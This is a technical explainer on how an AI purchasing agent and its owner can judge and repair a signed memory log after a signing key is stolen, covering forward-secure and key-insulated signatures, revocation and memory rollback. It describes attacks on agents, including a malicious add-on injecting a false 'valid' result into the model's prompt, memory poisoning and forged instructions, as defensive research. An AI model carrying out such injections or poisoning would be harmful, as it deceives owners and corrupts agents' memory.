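In all six cases, the agent gets a log that verifies. *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2001) calls the fixed-key case an inherent weakness of ordinary signatures. An anchor deposited before the theft can replace the first two premises, because it dates the signed entries without relying on any key having been destroyed.

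### When the attacker replaces the checker

An intruder who controlled the agent's machine until an hour ago may have changed the program that checks the log. The intruder needs no cryptography to install a program that prints "valid" for every log, or one that works correctly except on the log with the false account number.

A language model calls a separate program to check signatures and receives the result as a line of text. A malicious add-on that can insert that line into the prompt can therefore lead the model to treat its memory as sound. An attacker can also let the real program check an authentic copy of the log, then load a different file into the prompt.

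The agent could test whether the checker rejects a deliberately altered entry. That would expose a checker that accepts everything, but not one that rejects every altered entry except the attacker's forgeries. Other tools on the same machine cannot confirm that the checker is sound either, because the attacker may have replaced them too.

In their model of log sealing, Dörre and Ottenhues avoid the problem by having the administrator both verify and read the log on a second machine. An agent's operator can do the same, then load exactly the bytes that passed verification into a fresh copy of the agent.

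Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that at least one of three conditions holds for their agent recorder: the verifier keys and monitors are uncompromised, the anchors remain available, or a copy of the log exists on another machine. This assumption seems too weak, because an anchor on a blockchain does not help an agent whose checking program no longer compares the log with it.

### The standing of each entry

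If the scheme, the key destruction and the checker all work as intended, whether an entry remains trustworthy depends on whether the signer sealed it before the compromise time. Suppose again that the purchasing agent uses hourly keys, and that the thief copies the key in the second hour, between entries 5 and 6.

| Status | Entries | What the agent may believe if they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed before the compromise | 1 to 3 | The signer wrote exactly this, in that hour |
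| Written earlier in the hour of the compromise | 4 and 5 | Either the signer or the thief wrote this version |
| Written after the compromise | 6 to 8 | Either the signer or the thief wrote this, and the thief may have directed the signer |
| Missing | Any that someone deleted | At most, that something is gone |

Entries 4 to 8 are the suspect interval, the part of the log that the attacker may have written or altered. Entries 4 and 5 are easier to recover than the later ones because a genuine version of each once existed, and a copy may survive in a backup or a supplier's mailbox. A genuine entry 7, by contrast, may never have existed. But if the attacker only copied the key and left, the real agent kept working and may have written most of the later entries itself.

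Missing entries are the hardest to reason about. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. The security company Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had kept most of its logs on the compromised servers, and that someone had tampered with the logs. According to the final report, quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the lack of suspicious entries could not show that nothing unauthorised had happened.

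In a forward-secure log, a reader can check whether a sealed epoch is missing any recorded entries. If the end marker for the first hour gives a count of three and the log contains three entries, the agent did not record a fourth, though it may have failed to record something that happened. The count is unreliable for the hour of the compromise, because the thief holds the key and can renumber the entries.

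### The first recorded sign of an attack

The owner can sort entries this way only if the compromise time is known, and it usually is not. Schneier and Kelsey expected real systems to log events such as attempts to break the tamper protection, and a successful attacker would want to remove those entries. But they conceded that an attack might leave no entry, so nobody can be certain that a machine was uncompromised before a given time. They also noted that a sneaky enough attacker might log a fake attack hours after the real one.

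In the purchasing example, the thief could use entry 8 to record a burst of failed logins followed by a successful one from an unknown address. An owner who dated the break-in to entry 8 would still trust entries 6 and 7, which record the invented delivery and approval. The first recorded sign of an attack therefore gives only the latest time the attack could have begun.

Misuse of a key is also a late sign of compromise. DigiNotar's intruder reached the network segment with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. Sometimes investigators never find the date of the compromise. The group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key dating from 2016. According to BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm 0558 and the signing key failure*, a US government review board reported that Microsoft had explored 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group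 got the key.

The release date of a security patch does not provide an earliest date either. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, on average, attackers first exploit a flaw about seven days before its patch is released.

Software that traces an intrusion to its source often relies on the records that are in doubt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection research handles time, lists several such systems, including PrioTracker and DepImpact, that assume the kernel, the audit system or the logs are trustworthy. It also lists a tool for reconstructing timelines that assumes the investigated computer's clock is right.

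### Estimating when the compromise began

An owner who cannot find the date of the compromise can still estimate the probability that it had begun by a given epoch. Suppose the alarm comes in epoch 100, every starting epoch was equally likely beforehand, and an intruder has a 0.9 chance of remaining unnoticed in each epoch.

An intruder who started in epoch *t* must have gone unnoticed for 100 − *t* epochs and then been noticed in epoch 100. The probability of that is 0.9^(100−*t*) × 0.1. Because all starting epochs were equally likely, these numbers are also the relative weights of the possible dates. Adding the weights up to epoch *s* and dividing by the total gives

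P(compromise had begun by epoch *s*) ≈ 0.9^(100−*s*).

The formula gives the chance that a thief could have forged an entry from epoch *s*, which is 35% for epoch 90, 12% for epoch 80 and 0.5% for epoch 50. It is approximate because the log has a first epoch, but the difference is negligible here. The chance that a thief did forge the entry is lower, because most thieves would leave most entries alone.

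The answer depends heavily on how well the intruder hides. If the intruder has a 0.99 chance of remaining unnoticed and the log began in epoch 1, the three figures become 85%, 71% and 38%. If that chance is 0.5, the figure for epoch 90 is 0.1%.

Other evidence can change the weights. If the agent installed a dubious add-on in epoch 60, and that made a break-in a hundred times as likely in that epoch as in any other, the chance that the compromise had begun by epoch 60 rises from 1.5% to 14%. But if an inspection in epoch 70 found nothing, and it would have caught an intruder four times out of five, the chance that the compromise had begun by epoch 70 falls from 4.2% to 0.9%.

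Security companies publish figures that can replace the invented 0.9. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who infiltrate companies as employees. Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days over 661 cases, with two days for customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring and five for those who called in its incident-response team. The two companies see different victims. Mandiant's figures come from targeted attacks, while 84% of Sophos's cases involved organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees.

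If an undetected intruder has the same chance of being noticed each day, and the median time to detection is *m* days, the chance that the compromise began more than *d* days before the alarm is 2^(−*d*/*m*).

| Median time to detection | Began over 7 days earlier | Over 30 days | Over 90 days | Days to go back for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 20% | 0.1% | Negligible | 13 |
| 14 days | 71% | 23% | 1.2% | 61 |
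| 122 days | 96% | 84% | 60% | 527 |

A single median understates the risk to old entries, because a few intruders stay far longer than the rest. If one intruder in ten comes from a group with a median stay of 122 days and the others from a group with a median of 14 days, the chance that the compromise is over 90 days old is 7% instead of 1.2%. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions using the stealthy BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average.

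The published durations are also probably too short, because investigators can date a break-in only from evidence that survives. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of logs are not enough to find where a BRICKSTORM intrusion began. Sophos found that log retention problems had doubled in a year, mainly because of firewalls that keep logs for only seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours.

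Dwell times start from the break-in, while the compromise time is when the attacker gets the signing key or controls the signer. The difference may be small. In Sophos's cases, attackers went after Active Directory, the Windows service that manages accounts and passwords, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. The key can also be compromised before the break-in, since malware may copy a credential long before anyone uses it. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the attackers themselves told the victim, so they chose the date of the alarm and a constant chance of detection is a poor model.

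The owner should set the cut-off according to what depends on each entry. If epoch 50 has a 0.5% chance of exposure, paying $20,000 to an account number recorded in that epoch carries an expected loss of up to $100, so it is worth phoning the supplier to check the number. A note about delivery hours from the same epoch doesn't justify a call.

A more detailed method gives each entry its own probability instead of using one cut-off for the whole log. *A Renewal Model of Intrusion* (2017) assigns a weight to every set of logged events that could make up an intrusion. The probability that an event belongs to the intrusion is the share of the total weight held by the sets that include it. A log of 1,000 events has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, but the algorithm adds up their weights in a number of steps proportional to 1,000². The calculation relies on the recorded events, so it does not help against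 a thief who has rewritten them.

### Detecting a second holder of the key

Copying a key leaves no trace by itself, so a second holder can be detected only when its behavior differs from the owner's. Milner, Cremers and colleagues point out in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* that a theft cannot be detected if the thief never visibly uses the secret, or if the thief behaves exactly as the owner would and the owner stops acting.

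*Cryptographic tamper evidence* (Itkis, 2003) presents signature schemes that force such a difference. An extra procedure, Div, takes two signatures and determines whether a forger made one of them, though it may not be able to tell which. Div works even if the forger has learned every secret in the system undetected and can choose what the real signer signs.

A certificate chain has a simple form of this property because the agent picks each new key pair at random. Suppose a thief copies *sk*₆, the private key for entry 6. The agent uses it to sign the real entry 6 and a new public key, while the thief uses it to sign a false entry 6 and a different public key. The chain then has two branches, and anyone who sees an entry from each can trace them back to two conflicting signatures under *pk*₆, the public key that matches *sk*₆.

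In Schneier and Kelsey's log, each key is a hash of the one before, so a thief with *A*₆ can wait, compute *A*₉ and add a false entry 9 after the agent's genuine entries 6 to 8. In the certificate chain, a thief with only *sk*₆ cannot do this, because *sk*₉ is generated randomly, not derived from *sk*₆.

The branching point also helps date the theft. The agent created *sk*₆ just before writing entry 5 and erased it after signing entry 6. If no backup kept a copy, somebody took the key between those two moments, regardless of the entries' timestamps. An intruder with continuing access could have taken earlier keys and chosen not to use them, so this again gives only the latest possible date for the first theft.

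Milner and colleagues show why the two sides should compare their whole message history, not just a message count. In one example, Alice and Bob number their messages. An attacker with both their keys sends extra messages to Bob, which puts his counter ahead of Alice's. The attacker then impersonates Bob to Alice until her counter catches up, so the counters show no sign of the attack. If each message instead carries a hash chain over everything exchanged so far, the attacker cannot return the chain to an earlier value, and the next honest message reveals the mismatch. The purchasing agent and the supplier's agent could include such a hash in their ordinary messages.

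Milner and colleagues want detection without false positives, so that a system can revoke a key automatically. An agent restored from a snapshot, or running as two copies, would break that guarantee by creating two branches when no one has stolen the key. The operator should rule out these causes before treating a fork as theft. The test also fails if the thief shuts down the real signer, because then only one branch grows.

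### Losing support without being false

Proof that a thief had the key does not show that any particular entry is false. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater stops the original reason from supporting the belief. For example, if someone sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to believe it is red, though it may well be.

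The theft of a key is an undercutting defeater for the entries it exposes, meaning that it weakens them as evidence without showing that they are false. Suppose a supplier delivers on half of all days, and entry 6 records a delivery. An honest agent would write that entry only if the goods had arrived, so the entry makes the delivery almost certain. A thief might write it either way. If the thief certainly wrote entry 6 and ignored whether the goods arrived, the chance of a delivery that day returns to 50%, so the agent should not conclude that the goods did not arrive.

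Some entries in the suspect interval deserve more suspicion than other unsupported claims. Suppliers rarely change their bank accounts, while a thief has an obvious reason to record a change, so a new account number in that interval is evidence of fraud.

Independent evidence can restore confidence in an entry's contents, such as the supplier's own delivery record or a bank statement that the owner downloads on another device. The evidence must come from a source the attacker could not have controlled, so other suspect entries in the same log do not count, even if they agree.

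Signatures from different parties are not necessarily independent. In the system that Ouyang and Hou describe, the program running the agent holds the signing keys of the user, the agent and the tools that may write to the agent's memory. An attacker who took over that program could forge a user's instruction and a matching tool result.

Corroboration does not show who wrote the entry. If the supplier confirms the delivery, the agent may rely on that fact without knowing whether its earlier self recorded it. Itkis and Xie (2003), in *Generalized Key-Evolving Signature Schemes or How to Foil an Armed Adversary*, argue that recovery should, where possible, invalidate signatures made with compromised keys. Honest entries in the suspect interval would then lose their authority along with the forged ones, but the facts the honest entries record may still be true.

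### Discarding true memories

If a log has a single aggregate signature, an attacker who damages one entry can make a cautious agent ignore the rest. Discarding whatever fails verification is also risky when each memory has its own signature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, proposes signing each stored memory's embedding (the list of numbers the agent uses to search by meaning) along with a digest of the content, the time and the author. When the agent retrieves a memory, its software discards any embedding that is unsigned or modified. An attacker could therefore hide any memory from the agent by changing one number in its embedding.

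An attacker can also get true entries discarded by faking an early break-in, the reverse of the trick Schneier and Kelsey described. An owner who finds a planted file that appears to show a key theft in epoch 10 could throw away 90 epochs of sound memory. The owner should check the origin of such evidence as carefully as the origin of the entries it discredits.

Even after a real theft, discarding the whole log is usually wasteful. In the example with an alarm in epoch 100 and a 0.9 chance of remaining unnoticed, the expected number of exposed epochs is 10, so an owner who deleted everything would lose about 90 sound epochs. If the owner instead distrusted only the epochs with at least a 5% chance of exposure, the last 29 would be suspect, of which about 19 would be sound on average.

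According to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, investigators listed 531 rogue DigiNotar certificates but could not establish the full number. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all the company's certificates, including the genuine ones. That was reasonable, because a website can get a new certificate elsewhere and a single forged one could expose many people. An agent's log entries are harder to replace, because the agent often has no other source for what it remembers.

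An agent should keep doubtful entries, mark them as doubtful, and decide how to use each one by comparing the harm of wrongly trusting it with the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If the entry containing the owner's payment rule is damaged, obeying the rule until the owner replies does little harm. If a waiver of that rule appears in an unverified entry, the agent should wait for confirmation before relying on it. Attackers could exploit this caution by forging a rule against paying a genuine supplier or contacting the owner, so an agent should never let an unverified entry stop it from asking the owner.

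## Restoring a trustworthy signing key

The purchasing agent cannot write trustworthy new entries while the thief can also sign, no matter how carefully it sorts its old ones. Continuing to evolve the key does not help, because in Schneier and Kelsey's log a thief who copied *A*₆ can compute every later key as quickly as the agent can. The same is true of Bellare and Miner's squaring scheme.

### Why a copied agent cannot prove who it is

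Suppose the thief copied the agent's entire disk and memory after entry 5. Both now contact the supplier, each claiming to be the firm's purchasing agent. No test will tell them apart if three things are true:

1. The attacker copied everything the agent knew.
2. The attacker has controlled every message to and from the agent since then, and could read, block or replace any of them.
3. The supplier has nothing to go on except the messages it receives.

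The argument does not depend on the signature scheme. The attacker runs the copied program from the copied state and lets it answer the supplier's questions. Whenever the program needs a random number, the copy draws its own, which looks just as random as the original's. The two therefore give any particular reply with the same probability, and

P(supplier accepts the copy) = P(supplier accepts the original).

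The copy passes any test that the original always passes. If both apply at once and the supplier has to choose one, it will choose correctly half the time.

A remedy has to make one of the three premises false.

| Remedy | Premise it removes |
|---|---|
| Part of the secret stays on another machine or inside a chip | The attacker copied everything |
| A message based on fresh randomness gets through untouched | The attacker controls every message |
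| The owner inspects the machine and vouches for its new key | The supplier has only the messages |

### Healing after a silent theft

*On Post-compromise Security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) gave the first formal definitions of security after a compromise. A protocol has post-compromise security if it still gives one party a security guarantee about its communication with another after an attacker has obtained the other party's secrets. Cryptographers had previously thought this impossible after a total compromise, according to *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018).

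The definitions cover weak and full compromise. In a weak compromise, the attacker can use the victim's long-term key for a while but never learns it, for example because the key is stored in a chip. Once the attacker loses access to the chip, the victim can again prove its identity with the key. In a full compromise, the attacker learns the key, and recovery depends on secrets that the two parties carry from one session to the next and keep changing.

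Changing those secrets takes fresh randomness and an exchange that the attacker does not interfere with. Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier share a key that the attacker has copied. They can replace it by running a Diffie–Hellman exchange, shown here with toy numbers.

1. The agent picks a random secret, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ after division by 23, which is 10.
2. The supplier picks a random secret, 7, and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17.
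3. The agent computes 17³ and the supplier computes 10⁷. Both get a remainder of 14.
4. Each hashes 14 together with the old shared key to get the new key, then erases the old secrets.

A thief who knows the old key and sees 10 and 17 still needs one of the random secrets to get 14. Finding one is easy with numbers this small but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. A thief who does no more than copy the agent's state and listen therefore loses access after one exchange.

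A thief who can change messages as well as read them can lock out the real agent. The thief intercepts the agent's 10, sends the supplier a different number, and authenticates it with the stolen key. The supplier then shares its new key with the thief instead of the agent. Cremers, Hale and Kohbrok (2019) point out in *Efficient Post-Compromise Security Beyond One Group* that this attacker must keep interfering with all the victim's communications to avoid detection. If the thief lets one genuine message through, the supplier will find that it does not match the new key.

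### Healing one verifier at a time

Cremers and colleagues also propose post-compromise secure signatures, in which the signer replaces its key pair using new randomness. In some forward-secure schemes, the signer can prepare all the certificates in advance, but it can't do that here because a thief would copy the prepared keys too.

The certificate chain already works this way. A thief who copied *sk*₆ and left cannot continue the agent's branch, but can still use the key years later to sign a different entry 6. The agent has recovered its identity with a supplier who has the genuine entry 6, since the supplier will reject the thief's version, but not with a bank that has neither version, since the bank will accept whichever arrives first.

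Cremers and colleagues found the same problem in group messaging. Some groups use the Signal protocol's separate channel between each pair of members. If a thief steals a chief executive's keys in such a group, she can stop the thief from impersonating her to any employee by sending one update to the whole company. The thief can still deceive outsiders she had no channel with. In the 2019 draft of MLS, a standard that gives each group a shared key, the update restored security only in that group. The thief could start a new group with the same employees and impersonate her there, however many updates she sent. An agent should therefore send its new public key to every verifier, or publish it where all of them will look.

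Even a protocol proven to recover from a compromise may not do so in a finished product. *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* (2025) reports that the proofs for systems such as iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal do not carry over to what their users experience, possibly because of usability concerns. If a product lets people reconnect after losing their data, a thief can reconnect the same way. For example, if an operator lets an agent re-enrol with a password stored on its disk, anyone who copied the disk can re-enrol too.

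### When the intruder plants false keys

An intruder who copies an agent's private key can also replace the public keys the agent stores for other parties with false ones. *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins* (Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg, 2000) describes how this attack can continue after the intruder has left the machine. The intruder then needs only to control the victim's network connection. The other parties accept the intruder's messages as the victim's, and the victim accepts the intruder's messages as theirs.

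Two obvious ways to restore a trustworthy key fail. If the victim signs a new public key with the old private key, the intruder can use that same private key to sign a different public key. If the victim asks the others for signed acknowledgements, it will check them against the false public keys, so the intruder can sign acknowledgements that pass.

Canetti and colleagues conclude that recovery needs something the intruder could not alter, so they put the recovery program and one public key in read-only memory. An operator can approximate this with a disc or backup tape that the machine reads at each recovery or, if the intruder cannot take over the operating system, by having the system block changes to those files after start-up. The matching private key must be kept off the victim's machine, and the next three designs differ in where they keep it.

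### A second device that issues keys

In a key-insulated signature scheme, a well-protected device holds a master key and the signer holds only the key for the current period. *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes* (Dodis, Katz and colleagues, 2003) shows how to build such a scheme from any ordinary signature scheme.

1. The owner publishes the master public key, which never changes, and stores the master private key on the device.
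2. At the start of each period, the device generates a new key pair. It signs the new public key together with the period's number, and sends the signer the key pair and this certificate.
3. The signer erases the previous private key and signs entries with the new one.
4. A verifier checks the certificate with the master public key, then checks the entry with the period's public key.

If the purchasing agent gets a new key every day, a thief who copies Tuesday's key can sign entries for Tuesday only. The period number in the certificate prevents the thief from presenting Tuesday's key as Wednesday's. With Ed25519, the certificate adds 96 bytes a day to the log.

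In this basic version, anyone who controls the device can sign for the agent. The "strong" version adds a second private key, which the signer generates itself and never gives to the device, and requires every entry to be signed with both keys. A thief who steals only the master key then cannot forge entries. But a thief who copies the agent's own key in March and the master key in June can forge entries for every period, including those before March.

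The signer must also prove its identity when it asks for a new key. Dodis and colleagues warn that if the signer stores the credential for this, a thief who copies it can request later keys too. They suggest that a person type a password for each update, but an unattended agent has no one to type it. The owner could approve each day's key instead, or the device could send keys only over a cable to the agent's machine.

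Dodis and colleagues count it as an advantage that the user can request the key for an earlier period and sign a document for that date. This is dangerous for a log, because a thief with the update credential could request Monday's key on Thursday and write a false history of Monday. A device that serves an agent's log should keep a count of the periods and reject requests for earlier keys.

### Two halves that keep changing

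Itkis and Reyzin (2002), in *SiBIR*, object that a key-insulated scheme can fail even if an attacker compromises the two machines months apart. In their intrusion-resilient scheme, the signer and a "home base" each hold half of a secret, and they can change both halves without changing the secret.

The secret is the product of the two halves. Suppose the secret is 30, the signer holds 5 and the base holds 6. To refresh the halves, the base picks a random number, say 2, and sends it to the signer. The base divides its half by 2 and the signer multiplies its half by 2, so the signer now holds 10 and the base holds 3, which still multiply to 30. A thief who copied the signer's 5 before the refresh and the base's 3 afterwards can't recover the secret, because 5 times 3 is 15.

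The scheme never assembles the whole secret, even to produce the signing keys. In an example with three periods, the exponents are 3, 5 and 7, and the 105th power of a secret *S* is a public value *P*. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number whose factors nobody has kept.

- The key for period 1 is *S*³⁵, because its cube is *P*.
- The key for period 2 is *S*²¹, because its fifth power is *P*.
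- The key for period 3 is *S*¹⁵, because its seventh power is *P*.

If the signer holds *s* and the base holds *b*, with *S* = *s* × *b*, the base computes *b*²¹ and sends it to the signer, which multiplies it by *s*²¹ to get the key for period 2. As soon as the signer has the key for period 1, each side cubes its half and erases the original. The cubed halves are enough to compute the keys for periods 2 and 3, but recovering the key for period 1 would require a cube root, which nobody knows how to compute without the factors.

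A thief who copies the signer's secrets in period 2 can sign only for period 2. Someone who continuously watches the base learns nothing useful unless they also break into the signer. A thief who gets both the signer's and the base's secrets, with no refresh in between, can sign for the current period and all later ones, but not for earlier ones. A key-insulated scheme does not guarantee this protection for earlier periods.

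The thief can also keep the stolen half up to date by intercepting every update and refresh message after the theft, until the thief misses one. Encrypting the messages with a fixed key stored on the signer does not help, because the thief copied that key too. A new Diffie–Hellman exchange for each update would prevent a thief who only listens from reading the messages.

Itkis and Reyzin could prove the scheme secure only against somewhat restricted attackers, such as those who decide in advance which secrets to steal. The scheme also relies on the same kind of mathematics as RSA, which a large quantum computer would break. Dodis and colleagues recommend their own simpler schemes when the owner can guarantee that the second device is physically secure. That seems reasonable for a small firm, which could keep the device in a locked office and connect it only to the agent.

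### Keys split among several machines

A proactive scheme splits a private key into shares held by several machines, which can jointly sign a message without reassembling the key. The machines also replace their shares at regular intervals.

In a toy example modulo 101, the key is 50 and any two of three machines can sign. The owner picks a random slope, 7, and gives the machines the values of 50 + 7*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 64 and 71. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key.

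To refresh the shares, each machine picks a random line that is zero at *x* = 0 and gives every machine its value on that line to add to its share. If the slopes add up to 20, the new shares are 77, 3 and 30. They lie on a steeper line that still starts at 50. A thief who has the first machine's old share, 57, and the second machine's new one, 3, would calculate a key of 10. The thief can break into all three machines over the years without learning the key, as long as no two break-ins happen between the same two refreshes.

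Canetti and colleagues use a split key of this kind to help machines recover from the attack with false public keys. Every machine has the joint public key in read-only memory. A time unit may last for hours or months, and at the start of each one a machine goes through these steps:

1. It generates a new key pair from fresh randomness.
2. It sends the new public key to the other machines, which jointly sign a certificate with the machine's name, the time unit and the key.
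3. It checks the certificate with the joint public key.
4. It gets a new share of the joint private key and erases the old one.
5. If it fails to get a valid certificate or a new share, it raises an alarm.

The machines issue each machine at most one certificate per time unit. If an impostor obtains the purchasing agent's certificate, the real agent will not get one and will know that something is wrong. Its alarm must reach the owner by a route the intruder cannot block, such as a monitor on a separate network.

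The method works if the attacker breaks into or largely cuts off fewer than half the machines in any time unit. Every machine must also erase its old shares, because a thief who finds enough of them from the same time unit can reconstruct the joint key. An agent's owner could place the three shares on the agent's host, the office server and a machine at another provider.

| Design | What the signer holds | What stealing the signer's secrets exposes | What else the thief needs to sign for other periods |
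|---|---|---|---|
| Key-insulated, strong version | The period's key and its own second key | The current period | The master key, at any time, for every period; or the update credential |
| Intrusion-resilient | The period's key and half of the secret | The current period | The base's half before a refresh, for all later periods; or every update message |
| Split and refreshed | The period's certified key and one share | The current time unit | Enough other shares from the same time unit, for every period |

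An intruder who stays on the agent's machine gets each new key as it arrives, whichever design the owner chooses. Ma and Tsudik explain that nothing can protect entries written after a takeover, except in such designs, but the exception helps only once the intruder has gone. Within each period, the agent should still evolve its key after every entry, so that someone who steals the key on Tuesday afternoon cannot forge Tuesday morning's entries. The simplest way to arrange this is for the second device to certify the first key of a new certificate chain each day.

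### Rebuilding the signer

The owner of the purchasing agent can recover in five steps. Their order matters because an intruder who still has access will soon steal any new key. During recovery, the owner should tell the supplier and the bank not to act on anything new from the agent.

The first step is to remove the intruder. The owner disconnects the machine, copies its disk for investigators, and cancels every password and access token that was on it, including any credential the agent had for requesting new keys.

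The second is to rebuild the signer from a clean copy of the software, such as an installation image whose digest the owner recorded elsewhere. A recent backup is not good enough, because it may contain the intruder's programs. The rebuilt signer then generates its new key. Canetti and Herzberg explain in *Maintaining security in the presence of transient faults* that this seems to require fresh randomness, because the departing intruder knows everything that was in the machine's memory. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can undo this precaution by restarting its random-number generator from a state the intruder has copied.

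The third step is to certify the new public key with a root key that has never been on the agent's machine. The owner keeps the root private key on a device with no network connection, or splits it among several. Verifiers get the root public key from the owner when they start dealing with the agent. The certificate contains the agent's name, the new public key, a serial number and a starting date. Before signing it, the owner compares the public key's digest on the rebuilt machine with the one on the root device, in case someone replaced the key in transit. Without a root key, the owner has to contact every verifier personally.

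### Revoking the old key from a date

The fourth step is to revoke the old key, effective from the earliest time the thief may have had it. A revocation date is of little use unless verifiers can independently determine when a signature was made.

Suppose the agent used one fixed key, and the owner revokes it from noon on 10 March. On 15 March the thief signs a change to the supplier's account number and dates it 9 March. The signature is valid and the date is earlier than the revocation, so a verifier who checks only those two things will accept the change. The verifier needs evidence that the thief could not produce, such as a time-stamp from an outside service or a signature made with an earlier epoch's key that was destroyed before the theft.

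| Signature made with the old key | Should the verifier accept it as the agent's? |
|---|---|
| Dated 9 March by the signer, with no other evidence | No |
| Dated 9 March by the signer, time-stamped on 12 March | No |
| Time-stamped by an honest service on 9 March | Yes |
| From epoch 5 of a forward-secure key revoked from epoch 6 | Yes, if no copy of the key for epoch 5 survived |

A verifier's own records can also serve as evidence. If the supplier received a signed order on 8 March and kept it, the supplier knows the signature existed before the theft, though a bank may want better proof.

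Investigators may later find that the break-in happened earlier than the owner thought, so the owner must be able to change the revocation date to an earlier one. Each revocation notice therefore needs a serial number and the root key's signature. Verifiers should keep the notice with the highest number, because the thief may send them an older one with a later revocation date. The thief may also block the new notice. Certificates that expire after a day limit how long blocking works, since the thief cannot renew them without the root key or the device that issues them.

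Itkis and Reyzin suggest that short key periods could make revocation unnecessary for websites. Revoking a website's certificate typically takes about a day, so if the site's key changes faster than that, the site will be secure again before most users could learn of a theft. This works because a visitor only needs to know whether the site is genuine now. But a thief who has a log's key for Tuesday can use it years later to sign entries for Tuesday, so the log's readers will always need to know that the key was stolen.

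Verifiers who arrive after the theft have seen neither the old log nor the warnings. Newcomers to a blockchain face a similar problem, and Ethereum has them get a recent checkpoint from a source they trust. Nieto and colleagues call this unsatisfactory, or even circular, in a system meant to create agreement without such a source. An agent's verifiers already rely on its owner for the root public key, so the owner can also give newcomers the current certificate and revocation notice.

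### Recording the break

The last step is to record the break in the log. Without this record, the restarted agent might treat the old key as sound or mistake the gap in its history for a disk failure. The new signer therefore starts with entry 9, which contains the detection time, the revocation notice, the new certificate and a digest of the old log as the owner found it.

The digest matters because the thief still has the old key and can keep producing new versions of entries 6 to 8. Once the owner has anchored entry 9 with an outside service, nobody can pass off a later version of those entries as the one found after the theft. The agent should still treat entries 6 to 8 as suspect.

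A verifier should accept an entry like this only if the root key has signed both the certificate and the revocation notice. Otherwise a thief with the agent's old key could falsely report a theft, revoke the real agent's key and replace it with their own.

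## Repairing memory after a compromise

The new signing key protects entry 9 and everything after it but leaves entries 6 to 8 in doubt. Suppose the thief forged entry 6, recording a delivery from a sham firm, and entry 7, recording the owner's approval of that firm's $20,000 invoice. The real agent relied on both, paid the invoice and recorded the payment as entry 8. The owner knows only that somebody stole the key after entry 5, so any of the three entries may be false.

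Signing the old entries again with the new key would let the whole memory verify under one certificate, but it would also remove the reason verifiers have to doubt entry 7, which is that its signature comes from a revoked key. The same false approval would then have a signature from a key that nobody has stolen, and the revocation notice would no longer cover it. The digest of the old log in entry 9 doesn't create this problem, because it records only what the owner found after the theft and doesn't certify that the contents are true.

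### Three repairs

The owner can roll the agent's memory back to the last trusted entry, quarantine the entries from the suspect interval, or re-establish them one by one from sources the thief could not have controlled.

| Repair | What the agent can use | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Return to entry 5 | Entries 1 to 5 | All knowledge of the $20,000 payment |
| Quarantine entries 6 to 8 | Entries 1 to 5 | Use of entry 8 until somebody confirms it |
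| Re-establish entries | Entries 1 to 5 and whatever outside evidence confirms | Time, and any true entry with no outside source |

Returning to entry 5 is quick and doesn't require judging individual entries. But an agent that has forgotten the payment cannot ask the bank to recall it. If entry 8 had recorded a genuine order instead, the agent might place it again.

The owner re-establishes the entries by checking each against outside evidence. The warehouse has no trace of the delivery in entry 6, the owner never gave the approval in entry 7, and the bank statement confirms the payment in entry 8. The agent then writes entry 10, which records the payment and cites the bank statement as its source. This method cannot recover a fact that only the agent recorded, such as a price quoted in a chat that nobody else saved.

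The sensible order is to quarantine everything first, since that destroys nothing, and then re-establish the entries that matter.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure such repairs. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 27 of 435 works covered rollback and that none measured recovery. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) then tested whether agents could clean their own memory. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. In each case, hostile text entered the agent's memory during an ordinary task, and a later request to repair the memory did not name the false item.

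When the poisoning had succeeded, the agents removed or neutralised the false entry 86.3% of the time, but they kept all the required genuine memories only 62.5% of the time. They did both in 56.1% of cases. Results varied widely with the combination of memory system, model and agent program. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), the success rate was 93% in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes, another agent program. An owner should therefore check whether the false entry is gone and what else the agent has deleted.

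*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 planted entries. Its scoring gives zero both for doing nothing and for wiping the whole memory. Rollback and records of each entry's origin were the most effective tools. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1, because the planted entries read like ordinary facts. Every non-destructive automatic method failed when a hostile instruction was part of an otherwise true entry, since removing the instruction also removed the true content. The format's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

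### Whether memory systems enforce revocation

Quarantine works only if the memory system stops giving the marked entries to the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. They gave each system an old policy that permitted something harmful, such as exporting personal data to outside vendors, and a new one that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question and passed whatever the system returned to a model, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

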